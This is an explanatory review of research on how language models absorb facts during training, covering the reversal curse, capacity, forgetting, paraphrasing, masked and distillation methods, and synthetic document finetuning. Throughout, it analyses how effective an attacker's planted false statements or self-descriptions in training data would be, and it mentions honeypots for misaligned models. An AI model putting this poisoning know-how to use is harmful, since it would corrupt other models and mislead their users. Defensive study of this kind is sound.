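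Berglund and colleagues tentatively suggest that training on "A is B" adjusts the weights so that the model can predict B after processing A. This may store information about B with the representation of A, but the training sentence doesn't require the model to predict A from B. The biography results fit this explanation. Varying the biographies helped models answer questions that gave a name and asked for an attribute, but Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models, too, failed when questions gave an attribute and asked for the name.

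The same limit applies to instructions about behavior. In two datasets, each instruction paired a question with the answer to use. One dataset put the question first, and the other put the answer first. The researchers included matching examples for 1,000 of the 1,100 instructions and tested Llama models on the other 100. Accuracy was above 80% when the question came first and below 7%, probably chance level, when the answer came first.

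A poison's effect therefore depends on whether its descriptions vary in a way that matches how later prompts will require the fact. Hundreds of rewordings that state the fact in one order may have no effect on a prompt that requires the other order, so a defender who counts how often a false claim appears in a corpus may overestimate how many questions it will affect. Freely written paraphrases are likely to include both orders, as some of those in the chatbot experiments did, but claims that many people repeat in a standard form may not.

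The reversal curse also affects newer models. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues finetuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the celebrity data and had it choose between four names for each description. The model scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it tended to choose names that had appeared after descriptions in training. With the whole dataset in the prompt, it scored close to 100%. Finetuning worked about as well once a model had added rephrasings, reversals and other inferences to the dataset.

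Lampinen and colleagues also found a partial exception: ordinary finetuning produced some success on reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of related knowledge. In their example, a model learns that birds include eagles and must infer that eagles are a type of bird. If the training data also include the fact that eagles have wings, the model has another way to infer this. A planted claim surrounded by consistent supporting details might therefore be usable in more directions than an isolated one.

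Written reasoning helps only partly. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, 2026) finetuned the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash on similar celebrity data, with paraphrases. Without written reasoning, the model failed on reversals even with 16 attempts. When they trained it to reason before answering, it learned to list people it remembered and check each one's description against the question. This avoids the reversal problem because every check runs from name to description. Accuracy improved but stayed well below what the model achieved with the data in its prompt. The test used only 120 names, and searching memory this way would presumably work less well with thousands.

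*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) provides evidence that models store the two directions of a fact separately. Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion weights, scored close to zero on reversals after standard finetuning. Training methods that make the model restore hidden words gave better results, but only if the hidden words sometimes included the name the test would ask for. Otherwise, accuracy was 0%. Even in models that succeeded, the internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if the model had learned two facts.

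### Later chatbot experiments

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) reused two chatbots from the original study, Pangolin and the one that answers incorrectly, and added Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 varied questions and answers describing each chatbot, without examples of its behavior.

Another test put examples of a chatbot's responses in the conversation and asked the model for its own name, instead of asking it to act as a named chatbot. This requires abduction, which means inferring the most likely explanation for an observation. After at least one response in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, but it also did so 49% of the time with no examples. It did not reliably identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini failed with all three.

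Imran and colleagues also found that descriptions made a behavior easier to train by imitation, as the descriptions in the reinforcement learning experiment had made it easier to train by reward. They finetuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on responses with a growing share of words that begin with vowels. The model that had trained on the descriptions used such words half the time after four rounds, while a control model needed all seven. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference. The evidence comes from a single behavior.

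The weak result on combining two documents is probably the most dated of the 2023 findings. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, notes that GPT-3 was much weaker than recent models at multi-step reasoning, and points to 2025 tests in which newer models combined two or three facts from pretraining without writing out the steps. Those facts may have appeared in pretraining many times and in many forms, so the tests don't show that a model could combine facts from a few newly planted sentences. Written reasoning helps further. After Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason about newly learned facts, it combined pairs of them about as well as when the whole dataset was in its prompt.

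None of these later studies repeated the comparison between 300 copies and 300 paraphrases of a chatbot's description. Imran and colleagues gave every model that trained on descriptions the same varied set, so their results can't show whether GPT-4o needed 300 versions or whether 30 would have been enough.

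## 2024: how many exposures a fact needs, and where rewording stops helping

The 2023 experiments showed that varied wording matters, but not how many exposures a fact needs or when further rewording stops helping. Researchers measured both in 2024, using models of at most 8 billion weights. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have confirmed some of their numbers and revised others.

### Two bits per parameter

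Allen-Zhu and Li used their invented biographies again to measure how much knowledge a model can store, counted in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so choosing a birth city from 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. A person's attributes total 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

If a model gives probability p to the correct value out of D equally likely ones, it has learned log₂ D + log₂ p bits. A model that gives the right city a probability of 1 scores the full 7.6 bits, and one that gives all 200 cities the same probability scores zero. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the bits for everyone in the dataset, including those for names, and divided by the number of parameters (weights).

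The models had 1 million to 500 million parameters, and the datasets covered 10,000 to 10 million people. Nearly every exposure used a new choice and order of sentence templates. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain.

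After 100 exposures to each fact, the best models stored only about 1 bit per parameter. Model design also mattered more than it did at 1,000 exposures, where Llama and Mistral designs matched GPT-2. At 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as they did.

The limit applies to the total a model stores, so it doesn't mean that a model learns half of any fact it sees 100 times. One more person's birth city would take up the capacity of only four to eight parameters, so there will always be room for a single planted fact. The obstacle to planting it is competition from the rest of the training data.

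Allen-Zhu and Li measured this competition by mixing the biographies with "junk", which made up seven eighths of the training tokens. The junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom the model never saw twice. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the junk reduced the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of up to 20. Compared with 100 exposures without junk, capacity was still three times lower with 300 exposures and 1.3 times lower with 1,000. Capacity did not fall when the junk repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people.

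Many facts on the web appear only once or twice, so 100 exposures to a rare fact may teach a model much less than in an experiment that leaves such facts out. The source of a fact could offset this. When Allen-Zhu and Li put the same marker at the start of every useful biography, the reduction in stored knowledge at 100 exposures shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. They compare the marker to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, which could teach a model that the text is worth storing. A planted statement might likewise be easier to learn from a site full of well-repeated facts, though they didn't test this.

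Later measurements differ from the figure of 2 bits per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random data, which leaves nothing to generalize from, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter in a different family of models that memorized random labels. In both studies, capacity grew roughly in proportion to model size, as the law predicts, but the number of bits per parameter depends on the model, the data and the counting method.

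### How a model gains and loses a fact

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) followed individual facts through training to see what each exposure contributed, which a capacity measurement at the end of training can't show. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model with public training data, and resumed pretraining on the original data with some additions.

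The additions were 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. The model saw 40 of them once, another 40 ten times in the same wording, and the last 40 ten times in different paraphrases. Repeated exposures were 100 training steps apart. Training then continued without the passages for 1,500 steps. Each step covered about 4 million tokens.

Throughout, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to a short phrase at the end of a test sentence. Some test sentences came directly from the passage, some were rewordings, and some required combining facts from several sentences. The researchers didn't check whether the model could answer questions in its own words.

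Each exposure immediately raised the log probability, which then declined. The rise was largest for exact sentences, smaller for reworded ones and smallest for combined facts. It was also larger in the model with 7 billion weights than in the one with 1 billion, but models further into pretraining didn't learn more from an exposure.

Passages that appeared once had the largest average gain per exposure, because the first exposure had the most effect. When a passage appeared ten times, exact copies produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases on all three kinds of test, including the reworded sentences. But the model forgot the copies faster, and about 1,000 steps after the last exposure the remaining gains were similar. With paraphrases, the model did almost as well on reworded sentences as on exact ones.

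Ten paraphrases therefore did no better overall than ten copies, although varied wording had helped greatly in the biography experiments. The difference may be partly due to how the models were tested. The reworded test sentences still ended with the same phrase as the originals and kept much of the context before it, while the biography questions kept little except the name.

### The forgetting law and the spacing of exposures

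Chang and colleagues describe forgetting with a simple formula. Let R be the share of the gain that remains, measured from its peak after the last exposure. Between t₁ and t₂ steps after that peak, R changes by approximately

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a log₁₀(t₂ / t₁).

The paper calls this a power law, but the formula is logarithmic: each tenfold increase in elapsed time removes the same share, a, of the original gain. A larger value of a means faster forgetting. The values for the 7-billion-weight model were:

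| Test sentence | Copies, after 500 billion tokens | Paraphrases, after 500 billion tokens | Copies, after 1.5 trillion tokens | Paraphrases, after 1.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Reworded | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Combined facts | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The claim that a model forgets duplicates faster than paraphrases held in most of these comparisons, but the difference was small. Late in pretraining, the model forgot combined facts faster when it had seen them paraphrased. In the 1-billion-weight model after 500 billion tokens, paraphrases had no advantage on any of the three tests.

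R falls steadily with the logarithm of elapsed training time, so it eventually reaches zero. Chang and colleagues call the time this takes the learnability threshold. If a fact recurs at longer intervals than this, the model loses each gain before the next exposure, and its knowledge of the fact never builds up, however long training lasts.

As an example, take the model after 500 billion tokens, with paraphrases and reworded test sentences. The value of a is 0.23, and the fitted line reaches zero after about 87 billion tokens. After 1 billion tokens, the remaining share is 0.23 × log₁₀(87 / 1), or about 45%. For evenly spaced exposures, this gives:

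| Tokens between exposures | Exposures in a trillion tokens | Share of a gain left at the next exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 45% |
| 10 billion | 100 | 22% |
| 100 billion | 10 | 0% |

In the first two cases, a new exposure adds to what is left of the previous one's effect, and the fact becomes steadily more probable up to a point. In the third, each exposure starts from nothing. If this is right, a fixed number of planted statements becomes less effective as the corpus grows, because the gaps between them widen.

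The threshold is a rough extrapolation, because the researchers tracked forgetting for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure. It also depends on training settings such as batch size. With batches one sixteenth the size, each exposure had a larger immediate effect, but the threshold in this example fell from 87 billion tokens to about 2.5 billion. A fact that recurred every 10 billion tokens would then be forgotten each time before it appeared again.

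Later studies confirm the general pattern of accumulation and forgetting. *Hubble* (2025) inserted texts 256 times during pretraining and found that models began to forget them once the insertions stopped. By the end of training, models that had seen the texts only early remembered them less well than models that had seen them late.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect of single exposures more precisely. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion weights, replacing a small part of the data with new documents. They chose these documents by flipping a coin between the two in each pair of similar documents. They could then compare their model with the released one, which had trained on otherwise identical data.

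One exposure raised the average probability of each token in a document by about 2%. The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures, up to the maximum of 32. Documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of the run kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. But after Banaei and colleagues put the model through OLMo's full post-training, 89% of the average effect remained. Post-training on unrelated material may therefore do little to remove a planted text. This experiment measured how well the model predicted the documents, so it is weak evidence of whether the model could use the facts in them.

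Models also seem to retain familiar material longer. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that finetuning a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on chemistry text caused less forgetting of examples that the model already predicted well when pretraining ended.

The number of exposures alone is a poor predictor of which facts a model will learn. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through pretraining and found that models learned some after 1 to 10 exposures and forgot others after more than 1,000. *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) found that recall of inserted facts rose with the number of insertions up to a peak and then fell, and that larger models reached the peak sooner.

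### Where rephrasing stops paying

Developers who want a model to learn a small set of documents can have another model rephrase them as many times as they like. Yang, Band and colleagues tested how much this helps in *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024). They took 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, and continued pretraining the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on different versions of them. They then asked it 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions about the texts, which it had to answer without access to the originals.

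The model answered 39.5% of questions correctly before training and 38.2% after training on the original texts. Yang and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of text damaged the model's general abilities, and that each fact appeared in too few forms for the model to learn it well.

Next, they had GPT-4 rephrase the texts repeatedly, using three different instructions. Accuracy improved, but more slowly as the amount of text grew. They stopped at 38 million tokens, about 29 times the size of the source, because by then rephrasing clearly improved accuracy less than their own method, EntiGraph.

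In EntiGraph, a language model first lists the important people, places, objects and ideas in a document, then writes new texts about how two or three of them relate to each other in that document. Training on the resulting 455 million tokens, 350 times the size of the source, raised accuracy to 56.2%. Over the range tested, each doubling of the text added about the same number of percentage points. The total gain was 80% of the gain Llama 3 achieved when it could look up passages from the originals while answering.

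Yang and colleagues argue that EntiGraph rearranges knowledge rather than creating it. Suppose one chapter of a book says that Ilse is captain of the *Heron*, and another says that the *Heron* sank off Malta. A model trained on the book may learn both facts without connecting Ilse to Malta. Rephrasing each chapter still doesn't connect the two facts, but a text about both Ilse and Malta has to state the connection.

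They turned this into a mathematical model in which a language model knows only the relations that its training text states. After t synthetic texts, the share of relations it knows is approximately

K(t) ≈ p + C(1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ).

Here, p is the share of relations stated in the source, and C is set by the share that a reader could deduce from it. The relations fall into groups that the synthetic texts cover at different rates. μ(k) is the proportion of relations in group k, and aₖ is the chance that a new text adds a given relation from that group. Accuracy rises quickly at first, then more slowly as the remaining relations are those that new texts are less likely to add, and levels off at p + C. Even EntiGraph must therefore stop helping once its texts have stated everything that follows from the source. The formula fits the measured accuracies well, but the experiment ended before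 they leveled off.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the relation texts also contain inferences and interpretation that the paraphrases lack. When Yang and colleagues checked 150 sentences from the EntiGraph texts, about half were subjective, and nearly all the rest were factually correct. They also ruled out that the model was mainly learning from GPT-4's greater ability. When a Llama model of the same size as the one being trained wrote the texts, accuracy was lower but rose at the same rate.

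Yang and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li for the premise that a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied statements of each fact. The capacity experiments show that 1,000 exposures are enough to fill a model to its limit, but they don't establish the minimum needed to teach it one more fact.

Lin and colleagues confirmed the rephrasing plateau in 2025 with far more text. Training on about 4 billion words of paraphrases gave 26% accuracy, while the same amount of synthetic questions gave 48%. Paraphrases stopped helping early, probably because a model can rephrase a document in only so many ways. The gains from synthetic questions also leveled off.

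Lin and colleagues' own method, Active Reading, was still improving at 4 billion words. A model proposes ways to study each document, such as drawing analogies, linking facts or testing itself, and then writes a text using each one. This raised accuracy to between 63% and 66%, about what the original model scored with the relevant documents in its prompt. Describing relations between entities is therefore only one way to get past the plateau. Other experiments have since used varied documents to implant false beliefs.

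### Noise in place of new wording

If rewording helps only by changing the surface of a sentence, disturbing the model's internal state might have the same effect. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Latent Paraphrasing* on Vicuna, a chat model with 7 billion weights. They added small networks that apply random noise in its early layers, and trained these networks on paraphrases of other sentences so that the noise would resemble the internal variation rewording causes. They then finetuned Vicuna on new facts, each stated in one sentence, and asked it questions about them.

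| Training on the new facts | SQuAD | StreamingQA | ArchivalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording | 66.3% | 82.1% | 62.6% |
| Original and paraphrases | 68.5% | 85.5% | 64.9% |
| One wording, with learned noise | 72.5% | 84.5% | 68.4% |

The columns are three sets of questions, and the scores count only exact answers. Noise scored higher than paraphrases on two sets and nearly as high on the third, although the paraphrased data were ten times larger. Using both worked better than using paraphrases alone.

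However, the training sentences were restatements of the test questions and answers, which made the task easy. When Kang and colleagues used ordinary articles about films from 2024, noise raised accuracy only from 13.4% to 16.3%. Noise can make a model depend less on the exact wording of a fact, but it can't add a connection that the text never states.

### What volume buys and what variety buys

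Allen-Zhu and Li's capacity experiments compared models that saw a single fixed biography of each person 1,000 times with models that saw the same facts 1,000 times in constantly changing wording. Both stored close to 2 bits per parameter. The models with fixed biographies stored slightly less, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to capacity wasted on memorizing sentence structure. But as the 2023 experiments had shown, such models can use almost none of this knowledge to answer questions. Models trained on varied biographies could use nearly all of what they had stored, except those at the limit of their capacity.

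A model stores a fact more firmly, and assigns it a higher probability, when it sees the fact more often. Closer spacing also helps because it leaves less time for forgetting between exposures. Varied wording mostly affects which prompts can retrieve the fact, and most of this benefit comes from the first few rewordings. After that, text that connects the fact to other facts helps more, because it lets the model answer questions that no paraphrase would cover.

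An attacker can't fully substitute repetition for varied wording, or the reverse. A thousand varied statements may still be too far apart in a very large corpus, and a model trained on a thousand copies of one sentence may be able to recite the fact but not use it. The copies could become more dangerous if a developer rewrites web text before training, since the rewriting might add the missing variety.

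## 2025: training methods that reduce the need for paraphrases

Nearly all the models described so far learned new facts by next-token prediction. Their need for varied wording more likely comes from this training method than from the nature of facts, because a model can often use a fact stated only once in its prompt.

Lampinen and colleagues tested this by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material in its prompt or as finetuning data. One dataset had 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the nouns, verbs and adjectives so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. With the articles in its prompt, the model did somewhat better on reworded statements than it did after finetuning, and much better on reversals and on conclusions that combine two statements. But putting the articles in the prompt gave almost no advantage on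 categories about which they stated only one fact.

### Predicting hidden words

Most language models are autoregressive, which means that they write one token at a time from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps. During its training, a program hides a random share t of the tokens in each text, and the model predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. The loss is

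(1/t) × Σ −log p,

where the sum covers the hidden tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The program picks a new t between 0 and 1 each time. Dividing by t stops heavily masked copies, which have more tokens to predict, from counting for more than lightly masked ones.

In *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) compared the diffusion model LLaDA with the autoregressive model Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion weights. They finetuned both on biographies of 100 invented people and on the openings of 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025. In some runs they added paraphrases that kept the information in its original order, five per biography and ten per article.

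Forward questions followed the order of the text, for example by naming a person and asking for the employer, and reverse questions reversed that order. Each score is the share of words in the correct answer that also appeared in the model's answer, so a partly correct answer earned some credit.

| Model and training | Paraphrases | Biographies, forward | Biographies, reverse | Wikipedia, forward | Wikipedia, reverse |
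|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, next token | No | 12.1% | 0.2% | 37.7% | 28.2% |
| Llama, next token | Yes | 96.2% | 0.1% | 68.5% | 39.6% |
| LLaDA, hidden tokens | No | 89.2% | 69.6% | 90.8% | 77.8% |
| LLaDA, hidden tokens | Yes | 99.1% | 85.7% | 90.0% | 78.5% |
| Llama, masked finetuning | No | 97.1% | 59.8% | 98.0% | 93.0% |
| Llama, masked finetuning | Yes | 96.5% | 81.6% | 90.5% | 79.4% |

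With next-token training, Llama needed paraphrases to answer forward questions about the biographies, and it still failed on the reverse questions. LLaDA did well on both kinds of question without paraphrases. For the Wikipedia articles, Pan and colleagues also tried paraphrases that changed the order of the information. These raised Llama's score on reverse questions from 39.6% to 62.8%, but its score on forward questions rose only from 68.5% to 72.1%.

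Autoregressive models differed in how much they needed paraphrases. On single sentences that gave a name and then a description, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion weights) scored 96.6% on forward questions after training on one wording, while Llama scored 37.4%. All these scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test questions to pick the best point in each training run. Without paraphrases, Llama's accuracy peaked early and then fell as training continued, but LLaDA's did not.

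LLaDA and Llama differ in more than their training objective, so Pan and colleagues tried hidden-word training on Llama itself. In their masked finetuning, the prompt contains a copy of a document with 5% to 95% of its tokens hidden, and the model learns to write out the complete original, still from left to right. This method nearly eliminated the need for paraphrases on forward questions (see the last two rows of the table). Each training step took about twice as much computation because every example contained the document twice, but nobody had to generate paraphrases.

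Two checks showed that the hidden words mattered. The benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced the masked copy with random tokens, so varying the text before the document was not enough. Training also failed when the copy in the prompt had no hidden words, because the model could then copy the document without learning anything from it.

### Why hiding words removes the dependence on order

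With next-token training, a model could learn to predict Mara Quill Benton's employer, Northway Freight, from her birth date and ignore her name. Suppose instead that a program hides the name, date and employer at random, each half the time. In about one pass out of eight, only the name is left visible, so the model has to predict the employer from the name. In another eighth, only the employer is visible, and the model has to predict the name from it. Over 100 passes, the model would train on each of these links about 12 times, using the same unchanged biography. A next-token model would need reordered biographies to get the same training. Training in both directions also helps explain why LLaDA could answer reverse questions.

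Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, found another reason diffusion models can reverse facts. They proved that, under certain assumptions, part of each update that improves prediction in one direction also improves it in the other, because the two directions share stored information. They found the expected signs in a one-layer model and in two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream.

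The explanation fits LLaDA better than it fits masked finetuning of Llama. When Llama reconstructs Mara's biography, it writes the birth date before the employer, so it can still rely on the date when predicting the employer. The masked copy lets it see later words, which may explain its success on reverse questions, but the large improvement on forward questions is harder to explain.

*KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at IBM that makes earlier facts unreliable more directly. It keeps next-token prediction but replaces some of the words the model reads with random ones or blanks, without changing the words the model has to predict. If the method sometimes replaces the birth date, the model can't depend on it to predict the employer.

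Pulivarthi and colleagues tested this on Mistral, an autoregressive model with 7 billion weights, using technical manuals, Wikipedia articles and documents about invented companies. Average accuracy was 17.6% after ordinary training and 27.7% with random replacements. On the company documents, training on the originals with blanks gave 26.8%, compared with 22.4% for ordinary training on nine times as much rephrased text. But the best results came from adding paraphrases, and the researchers say their method can't fully replace paraphrasing.

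Hiding words during training doesn't always work. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that older BERT-like masked models did not overcome the reversal curse. BERT's training hid a fixed share of words, usually 15%, whereas LLaDA's pretraining varied the share. In *FineTuneBench* (2024), which tested commercial finetuning services, masking words worked no better than training directly on questions and answers.

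### Training tasks that require the fact

Developers can also change the task without changing the training objective. Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence*, turned each of 126 facts about events in 2024 into four kinds of exercise. They finetuned models on one kind at a time, then tested them on reworded questions about the same facts.

| Training exercise | Average accuracy on reworded questions |
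|---|---|
| Answer a question about the fact | 48% |
| Fill in the missing information | 32% |
| Convert the fact to JSON, a structured data format | 20% |
| Translate the fact from French into English | 17% |

Most of the models scored between 5% and 10% before finetuning, so translation taught them little. Jan and colleagues attribute the differences to how much understanding each exercise requires. A simpler explanation is that the translation and JSON prompts already contain the fact, so the model can produce the right response by copying or translating it, as in Pan and colleagues' test with no hidden words. A question or a fill-in-the-blank prompt leaves out the answer, so the model has to store the fact to reduce the loss.

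The number of exposures is therefore a poor guide to learning if the task reveals the fact. The question exercise used only one wording per fact, but still taught models to answer many reworded questions. The models were much worse at applying the facts in a broader context. After training on questions and answers, the five models in the main comparison scored 21% to 30% on questions that required this. Larger models retained more. Accuracy on reworded questions rose from 38% for the Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights to 72% for the one with 72 billion.

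Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, examined more of the factors that could matter, beginning with two finetuning tasks for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the first, they trained models on conversations written in ten tones, such as sarcastic or formal, and another model matched their replies to the right tone 96.3% of the time. In the second, they trained models on 259 Wikipedia articles about events in 2024, and these models answered only 11% of questions about the articles correctly.

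The conversations were demonstrations and the articles were descriptions, but they also differed in the amount and type of information they contained. The researchers estimated that a tone contains only about five bits of information, while the articles contain hundreds of facts, many of them numerical. To separate these factors, they ran almost 4,000 experiments with two Gemini 1.5 models, varying the number and type of facts, the training format and the test. Each experiment used about 10,000 characters of training text per fact. They kept only test questions that a model answered correctly five times out of five when its prompt included the relevant information.

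Questions and answers were generally the best training format, and encyclopedia-style articles were among the worst. Training on questions worked better than training on articles even when the test was to fill in a blank in an article. Numbers were harder to learn than other facts. Accuracy fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of training text rose in proportion.

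Models had trouble using new facts as one step in a longer chain of reasoning, even after training on similar examples. This suggests a planted fact may be much less useful to an attacker when a task requires the model to recall it without being asked about it.

Facts about a character the model was supposed to play were about as easy to teach as facts about the outside world. But all the training data about characters were conversations in which the model answered as the character, so this result doesn't show that a model can act on a description of itself as easily as it can imitate a demonstration. Zhao and colleagues also held the amount of paraphrasing constant, so their experiments don't measure how many paraphrases a good training format saves.

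### Distillation from a model that can see the text

Another approach uses the model's ability to work with facts in its prompt. In prompt distillation, a teacher model sees a document and a question, while a student model sees only the question. The student learns to give each possible next token the same probability as the teacher does. If c is the document, q the question and a the answer, training brings

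P_student(aᵢ | q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁) close to P_teacher(aᵢ | c, q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

for every token aᵢ in the answer. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) points out that these probabilities contain much more information than the answer alone, because they also show how likely the teacher considers every alternative.

The student never trains on the document, so nobody has to paraphrase it. But a person or, more often, another model still has to write enough questions and answers to cover its contents. In an earlier version of the method, described in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023), a model instead wrote many continuations of a prompt that contained a definition. Distillation therefore replaces paraphrases of the document with other generated text. *AutoDataBench* (2026) treats writing this text as an open problem. It keeps the distillation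 procedure the same and tests how well models can turn raw documents into training material for it.

Distillation can also turn a description of a behavior into a demonstration of it. Suppose the teacher's prompt contains the note that the assistant Tern uses metric units, and Tern is asked how wide a door is. The teacher answers in centimeters, and the student learns to do the same without the note. A description planted in the teacher's prompt could influence the student this way if the generated questions happened to call for the behavior.

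### Automated paraphrasing

Other methods from this period still depend on paraphrases but have a model write them. *Knowledge-Instruct* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to extract individual facts from documents, make sure each one names its subject, and paraphrase them. A program then turns each paraphrase into the answer to a simple request, such as one for a fact about a company.

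They compared Knowledge-Instruct with other methods by training an 8-billion-weight Llama model on documents about 23 invented companies. Accuracy on 690 questions was 4.2% after training on the original documents and 17.7% after training on 100 rephrasings of each. It reached 53.5% with texts about relations between entities, produced with Yang and colleagues' method, and 81.8% with Knowledge-Instruct. Rewording whole documents may have helped so little because most facts still appeared mixed in with others. But the experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from isolating the facts and how much from the question-like format.

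*PASTA* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) combines paraphrases with questions. The experiments used 128 Japanese news articles about culture and entertainment and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights. In each round, the model trained on 200 paraphrases of each article, then on 50 questions and answers about it. A third stage trained it to prefer the correct answers over its own, in order to suppress outdated or invented information.

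Accuracy on newly generated questions rose from 2% to 54% after one round and reached 68% within seven. The researchers then cut each kind of data to a tenth:

| Paraphrases per article | Questions per article | After one round | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 54% | 68% |
| 20 | 50 | 32% | 63% |
| 200 | 5 | 20% | 49% |

Using fewer paraphrases mainly slowed learning, while using fewer questions did more lasting damage. But when the researchers left out the paraphrase stage entirely, accuracy never exceeded 32%. With 500 questions per article, accuracy reached 82% after two rounds. The articles were only about 500 characters long, though, so many of the new test questions probably resembled training questions. Each figure also comes from only 100 test questions, so small differences are unreliable.

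Lampinen and colleagues also automated the variety by having a model write rephrasings, reversals and inferences, which they added to the training data. For some of the inferences, the model read each document together with the rest of the dataset. Finetuning on the expanded data often worked better than putting the original dataset in the prompt.

In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a small set of carefully designed prompts to generate large amounts of training text. This simple version of the approach outperformed several more elaborate methods. They also found that using reinforcement learning to improve the generated text can work well on a small scale, but that the text becomes less varied as its volume grows.

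### The developer chooses the training method

In Pan and colleagues' experiment, Llama scored either 12.1% or 97.1% on forward questions after training on the same biographies in a single wording, depending on the training method. An attacker can't choose the training method, but could benefit if a developer switched to one that helps the model learn more from each text. A planted description that is too repetitive to work today might then work without being reworded.

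Diffusion models are still less common than autoregressive ones, but *Diffusion-Proof* (2026) notes that developers have scaled them to 100 billion weights. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) describes them as competitive at following instructions, coding and mathematics. Developers don't always have to train one from scratch. *dLLM* (2026) reports converting a small autoregressive model into a diffusion model by finetuning alone, although the converted model did worse than ordinary models on most tests.

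Diffusion training could also increase the number of exposures. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that repeated data is almost as useful as new data for up to 100 passes when training diffusion models, compared with about four passes for autoregressive models. If a developer short of data made 100 passes, the model would be trained on each planted sentence 100 times.

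The evidence that these methods reduce the need for paraphrases comes from finetuning on small sets of documents, where the new facts made up most or all of the training data. In pretraining, a planted statement would be a tiny part of the corpus, and the model might forget it between exposures. The studies mostly tested whether models could answer questions, and did not test whether hidden-word training would make a model act on a description of its own behavior.

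## 2025 and 2026: what varied documents add beyond paraphrases

Paraphrases usually keep a fact in the same context. Since 2025, researchers have also trained models on thousands of news articles, manuals, textbook passages and other documents that all treat one claim as true. The claim is usually false, so the model may have to act against what it learned in pretraining. The invented biographies and chatbots used in 2023 did not contradict anything the models had already learned.

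### Synthetic document finetuning

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out a recipe that several later studies follow. It starts from a "universe context", a detailed description of a world where the claim is true. A language model picks out the key facts and lists the types of document that might mention each one. It then generates ideas for documents of each type, writes the documents and revises them. The researchers finetune the target model on typically 40,000 of these documents, as if they were extra pretraining data.

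Safety researchers can give a model a chosen false belief to study how it behaves when it is wrong about its own situation. They can also replace its knowledge of a dangerous subject with errors, so that an attacker who gets past its safeguards receives useless instructions. Or they can set a honeypot, here a false belief that leads a misaligned model to do something easy to detect. An attacker who plants descriptions of a false fact would write text similar to the researchers', but would not control the rest of the training data.

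Wang and colleagues say that a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim across many contexts. By this standard, some beliefs were only partial. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents falsely stating that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. The model used the cube law to solve a physics problem, but rejected it when shown both laws and asked which was more likely to be true.

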